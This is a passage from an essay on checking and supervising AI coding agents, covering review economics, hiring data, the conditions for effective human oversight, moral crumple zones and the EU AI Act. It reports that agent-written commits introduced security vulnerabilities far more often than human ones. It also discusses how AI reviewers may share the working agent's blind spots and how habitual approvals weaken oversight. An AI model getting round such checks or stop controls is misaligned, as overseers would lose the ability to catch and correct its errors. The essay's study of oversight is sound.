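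Checking also gets more expensive as people lose experience. In the model, people gain experience from routine work or simulated practice, and it fades at a constant rate. If agents do half of the routine work people used to do, and nobody adds practice, experience eventually falls by half and each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that experts' corrections become training data, which makes the experts' own work cheaper to automate.

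The model is purely theoretical, and some of its assumptions are questionable. It assumes that agents' unverified work adds nothing to production, which is too harsh. In the earlier example, 96% of changes have no ordinary serious defect, and the company benefits from those even if nobody reviews them. The treatment of experience is also inconsistent. Experienced people check more cheaply in the core model, but each of their checks costs more in an extension where pay rises faster than experience. On that assumption, losing experience would make checking cheaper, unless scarcity also pushed up pay.

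### Can machines take over the checking?

The main assumption is that machines can't cheaply take over verification. This is partly true by definition, because Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once it can be measured, as with a unit test. That leaves "verification" to cover only what nobody has learned to measure yet. Most engineers would still call running the tests checking, and machines already do that.

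Catalini and colleagues consider AI checkers, whose cost also falls as computing power grows. But they warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, which would give companies false confidence. Their model includes a large penalty for such shared errors, but they don't estimate its size.

Mixing different models as reviewers didn't help in Yang and colleagues' coding benchmark, which partly supports the objection. But the best AI reviewer there found most of the bugs for about $3 per review, and Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggested that people can also miss the same problems a machine misses.

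Under the review rule, adding an AI reviewer can make human review cost more than it is worth, even if the human reviewer is as careful as ever. If an AI reviewer catches 70% of the ordinary defects for $3, its review is worth $56. Defects then remain in 1.2% of changes. A person who catches 40% of those adds only $9.60 in value, about a third of the $30 their review costs.

If the AI reviewer also catches 70% of the rare $400,000 defects, human review is worth $33.60, just above its cost. If it misses all of them, perhaps because the fault depends on a business rule nobody wrote down, human review is worth $89.60. So the paper's main assumption looks wrong for many ordinary coding errors, but it may hold for faults that depend on unstated intentions or take months to appear.

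### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, are more optimistic about engineers' jobs. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. Agents have made execution much easier, but it was never most of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 summary of research in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding takes 40% of an engineer's time and becomes instant, the engineer can finish at most 1.67 times as much work (1/0.6).

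They argue that deciding is hard to automate because it means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a particular decision, competitors can delegate it too, so people move on to decisions that still give their company an advantage. Delivering includes testing, integration and maintenance, and people have to be accountable for the result. To do either well, engineers need to understand both the code and the business.

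The best evidence for this comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

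| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain from AI shrinks at every step towards a finished product. Agents that work alongside a developer increased code eightfold but releases by only 20%. (Narayanan and Kapoor cite 30% for releases, but that figure is for all the AI tools. The 20% figure supports their argument slightly better.) Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. At that value, even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

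Counting releases may understate the benefit, since developers can put more into each one. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found little sign of a larger benefit in four app marketplaces, where total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

These results show where the bottleneck is now, but it may move. Demirer and colleagues write that it could ease if AI tools produce code that needs less review or take over later steps. Demirer told MIT's Sloan business school that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people do because AI isn't good at them. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that deciding and delivering are hard to automate for reasons other than AI's limited abilities.

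Catalini and colleagues expect that agents able to plan and learn will take over more of the judgement that other economists reserve for people. The evidence that they can do so is stronger for checking than for planning. AI reviewers improved greatly within five months in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and Meta already lets some low-risk code skip human review.

Agents also write plans, but Claude Code's users often reject these plans and still make most of the decisions about what to do. In *SWE-chat*, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50% in eight months. This shows that developers are handing over the coding, but not who decided what to build. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of commits written only by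 people, so giving up control still carries risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if agents become good at both, societies can use laws and norms to keep people accountable. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Their argument is a good reason to expect that companies will still need some engineers, but it doesn't establish how many, because one engineer might answer for work that ten people used to do.

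The number of jobs will depend on how much more software people want. If each engineer delivers 30% more, buyers have to want 30% more software to keep employment level. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand will grow at least that much, because they have seen no sign of a ceiling so far. They also doubt that people without engineering skills will do most of the new work, since the promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL made similar promises decades ago.

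People are publishing more code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that growth in new software packages rose to 23% on the main Python registry and 123% on the main Rust registry after coding agents arrived in February 2025. It cautions that these figures don't show how much of the software is usable or whether agents caused the increase.

### Employment, hiring and pay

So far, AI seems to have slowed the growth of software jobs without reversing it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that US employment of coders has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI. The estimate leaves out self-employed people, so engineers who started their own businesses may account for some of the slowdown.

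Hiring has fallen much further. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Open engineering jobs at technology companies worldwide grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% over the past year. Rachitsky also found more openings for product managers, who decide what to build, than at any time in nearly four years. Their share of hiring rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding remains valuable, although the number of product managers hired has not grown.

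AI can't explain the whole decline, because many things changed after 2022. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, isolate AI's effect at 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub when its assistant Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. They use the dates of each firm's regular contract reviews with GitHub, because early adopters had already been hiring more than other firms and comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. A review was a convenient time to buy Copilot, but firms had set their review schedules before it existed, so firms with early and late reviews should otherwise have followed similar hiring trends.

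One year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Only some firms adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals didn't change, which suggests the drop wasn't caused by general hiring freezes that coincided with the reviews.

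These firms hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers, while the number of experienced ones they hired didn't change. However, the experienced recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The firms didn't lay off more people, and their total technical workforce stayed about the same size over the first year.

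This is consistent with firms now needing fewer people to write code and more who can judge it, though Raymond and Dillon didn't measure how much checking anyone did. The data end in June 2025 and cover an assistant that suggested code and answered questions, so they can't show how today's agents affect hiring. Other causes also mattered a lot, since even at firms that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

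Other sources also show young workers doing badly. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites payroll data in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs was 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace. An earlier study that Catalini and colleagues cite found that such losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and that employment was stable or growing where AI mostly supported people's judgement. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that IT job postings in South Korea fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024 and that only 4.4% were for entry-level positions, but notes that it is hard to establish whether AI caused the decline in junior hiring.

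There is less evidence on pay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports findings from the Burning Glass Institute and Girls Who Code that postings for beginner developers fell by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. Companies may be paying more for people who can supervise and check AI. But if the seniors they hire are also better qualified, as Raymond and Dillon found, average pay could rise without anyone earning more for the same experience.

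It's even harder to tell how many employers want people to supervise agents. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings rose by 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles. But an "AI-related" job might involve training models, building products with them or supervising coding agents. Researchers can't tell which from the job title, so they would have to read the duties in each posting to count the supervisory jobs. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count yet.

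### Layoff announcements and layoff records

Layoffs linked to AI suggest a much more dramatic change, but some had other likely causes. In 2026, the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs and the social media company Snap about 1,000, and both cited AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and that an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts at Snap. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, the press linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

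Official records show very few layoffs due to AI. Since March 2025, companies that report mass layoffs in New York State have had to say whether automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026, one company had cited automation, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers in the state's notices. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may underreport AI as a cause.

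Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large job cuts because of what they expected AI to do, compared with 2% who had made them because of AI they were actually using.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it becomes capable enough. The records show that this had not happened by mid-2026, but they are weaker evidence about what more capable agents will do. The records also omit the main change Raymond and Dillon found, because a company doesn't file a notice when it decides not to hire a junior engineer.

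## Who answers for an agent's mistakes, and what powers does the supervisor need?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep employing engineers partly because somebody has to answer for the software. Suppose the online shop's payment code charges customers twice, and the records show which engineer approved the code. Blaming that engineer is fair only if they had a real chance of preventing the mistake.

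### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. *Causal power* means being able to change the system's behavior or its effects. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what would prevent it. *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

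Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as requirements for moral responsibility. They see an effective overseer as a morally responsible person who wants to do the job properly. They caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

If a company tells an engineer to approve 60 pull requests a day, the engineer has eight minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect, and each of those tasks involved one short function.

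| Condition | What the engineer has | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A button that rejects the change | Any effect, if a manager routinely merges rejected changes anyway |
| Epistemic access | The diff, the test results and the agent's summary | Time to read them and try the code |
| Self-control | Freedom to decide each case | Attention that lasts through 60 similar decisions |
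| Fitting intentions | A wish to release sound software | A target that doesn't punish rejections |

Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-option* for a choice that makes no real difference, such as pressing a broken stop button. A rejection that everyone ignores is a pseudo-option. If the rejection works but makes the engineer miss the day's target, the engineer still has causal power but also has a reason not to use it. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of problem a role conflict, and give the example of a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also check the AI's recommendations for unfairness. In the shop's case, an order to *approve* 60 pull requests, rather than review them, more or less settles the outcome in advance.

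This engineer is at best a weak overseer, but responsibility can be shared. Whoever set the target had the power to lower it and could have worked out that eight minutes wasn't enough.

Read literally, the definition excuses even an engineer who had an hour to read a change and didn't bother, because that engineer didn't know about the defect either. Most people would blame that engineer. It seems more sensible to ask whether the employer gave the engineer a reasonable chance to find the defect, which means looking at the workload as well as the approval.

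People's own sense of responsibility also seems to depend on having a choice. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those who had one. Engineers who see approval as a formality may feel less responsible for getting it right.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can be blamed despite having had limited control over it. This can happen by accident or by design. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology.

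One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where more than a third of a reactor's uranium core melted. The operators had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the operators thought there was too much water, because the control room had no direct indicator of the level and they had to infer it from a different tank. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and, to save time and money, had told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish objects that focusing on the operators' mistakes hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

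Elish applies the same idea to the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, much like an engineer on the loop while an agent works.

Software teams can unintentionally create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A pull request permanently records who approved it, but not how much time the reviewer was given or who decided that was enough.

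### Can requiring oversight make things worse?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and rules for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which people can override the algorithm, understand how it works and avoid relying on it too much.

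Green argues that the evidence is against relying on overrides, explanations or training. People are often free to override algorithms but tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists despite training.

Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system look safe. Because a person will check the algorithm, officials can adopt one they don't fully trust, then blame that person when it fails. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief himself had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time.

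Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before working out when it is effective. In some settings people have caught automated systems' errors, and researchers have learned more about what helps people catch them. In one design, a person chooses from a set of possible answers that the system has selected and that is very likely to include the right one. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions this way than when they chose from all the answers.

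The two positions overlap, because Green wants proof that overseers have what Sterz and colleagues say they need. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, and mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also doesn't want governments to remove the human and let algorithms decide alone. Green proposes making agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before they start.

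Green wrote about courts, police and welfare offices, where there is often no quick way to test whether a decision was right. Engineers can run the code and usually undo a bad change, so Green's criticism applies less to code review. It applies more strongly to permission prompts, because people approve most of them, apparently out of habit. A company that cites those approvals as its main safeguard is doing roughly what Green warns about. Before relying on its reviewers, the company could meet Green's standard by planting faults and measuring how many they catch.

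### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the rules for providers, the companies that develop such systems. They must design each system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

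- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on an AI system's output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The item on automation bias requires only awareness, which may not be enough to change what people do. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out this bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can also undermine oversight.

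The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

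Sterz and colleagues find that the two articles reflect most of their conditions, but that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the law. Neither article mentions the overseer's workload or protects an overseer who refuses to approve something, though a court might still decide that "necessary support" includes both.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. In general, a system on the market by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

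Even then, the duties almost certainly won't cover ordinary coding agents. Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), but it doesn't list software development. Helping to write the code for a lift or a medical device also doesn't make a coding agent a safety component of that product. The Omnibus limits that category to AI whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes AI that only assists users or automates work.

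The software an agent helps build can still be high-risk. If the shop used a coding agent to write a program that ranks job applicants and then sold it, the program would need human oversight, but the coding agent would not. Engineers in other fields are more likely to supervise a high-risk system directly, such as AI that keeps a machine from injuring its operator. The Omnibus moves such machinery under separate rules, which must reflect the same requirements and apply by 2 August 2028.

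The Act already requires every organisation that provides or deploys AI, including companies that use coding agents, to support its staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, organisations had to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate. The duty now gives the engineer with 60 pull requests some claim to training, but not to more time.

### Owners, sign-offs and stop buttons

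Because there is little law on coding agents, companies mostly decide for themselves who is responsible. One approach is to attach a person's name to every change. Many practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed want to know who will maintain AI-written code before they review it. A named owner is useful when, for example, payments fail overnight and somebody has to fix them. But by itself, naming an owner may only establish whom to blame, because it doesn't give that person any more time or knowledge.

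Another approach is to require a senior engineer's approval. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was introducing such a rule after a series of outages on its shopping site, one of which stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

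Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of an internal document for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. A senior vice president also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the site. That could mean automated checks rather than a senior engineer's signature, so it doesn't prove that Amazon introduced the reported rule.

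Amazon's account of the one AI-related incident is a good test of Elish's idea. The company attributed it to "user error" by an engineering team and called the cause "unrelated to AI", although an AI tool had supplied the wrong advice. Somebody had also failed to update the wiki. But Amazon acknowledged that its own systems had let the error spread further than they should have, so it didn't place all the blame on the engineer. Whether the engineer deserved any blame depends on how easily they could have checked the advice, which Amazon doesn't discuss.

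A sign-off rule can help if the senior engineer knows the system better and has time to review each change. But if ten junior engineers each submit six AI-assisted changes a day to the same senior engineer, that engineer has 60 to approve. The senior engineer would then replace the junior engineers as the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for mistakes there was too little time to catch.

A company can also give its engineers the power to stop a coding agent mid-task, as Article 14 requires for high-risk systems. For example, it could set up a central switch that halts any agent within 30 seconds of an engineer's order.

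An engineer who can stop an agent within thirty seconds can interrupt one that has spent an hour rewriting the wrong files. But a single command can delete a database before the engineer reacts, so irreversible actions still need approval beforehand. Stopping an agent can also cause damage. If the engineer stops it halfway through moving customer records, some records may be in both places and others in neither. Article 14's phrase about halting in a safe state would therefore be worth copying even where the law doesn't apply.

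### What the job description would have to grant

The shop could give its reviewing engineer a fairer job by writing the necessary powers into the job description:

> "You review up to 16 agent-written pull requests a day, and we set aside four hours for this. You can read each agent's full log and run its code before you decide. You may reject any change or stop any agent without asking first. Your manager can overrule you only in writing, and then answers for the decision. Delays caused by your rejections don't count against your targets."

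An engineer who does 16 reviews in four hours has 15 minutes for each. At that rate, 60 pull requests would take 15 hours, or nearly four engineers reviewing for four hours each, unless the shop sorts its changes by risk and sends fewer of them to a person. Fifteen minutes is only a starting point, and the right figure depends on the size of the changes and how much harm a mistake could do.

The engineer also needs to be told when an approved change turns out to be faulty, because otherwise they can't learn which checks to improve. Sterz and colleagues list feedback among the features that make a job motivating, along with variety, autonomy and a sense that the work matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends their four conditions with research on work design, and suggests that more satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

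The rule on overruling keeps responsibility with whoever had the final say, but it shouldn't make refusing harder than approving. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may avoid overriding it if they can't easily justify the decision. The shop could ask for the same short note for approvals and refusals, such as "Tested with a dropped connection, charged once" or "Couldn't tell what happens to a refund". An engineer who can't work out what a change does should be able to reject it for that reason alone.

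Protecting engineers who reject a change is probably the hardest of these promises to keep, because they need protection most when the rejection delays a launch that everyone else wants. The shop can check whether it keeps this promise by looking at what happened to the last few people who rejected a change. If nobody has ever done so just before a deadline, the changes may all have been sound, or the reviewers may not believe the promise.
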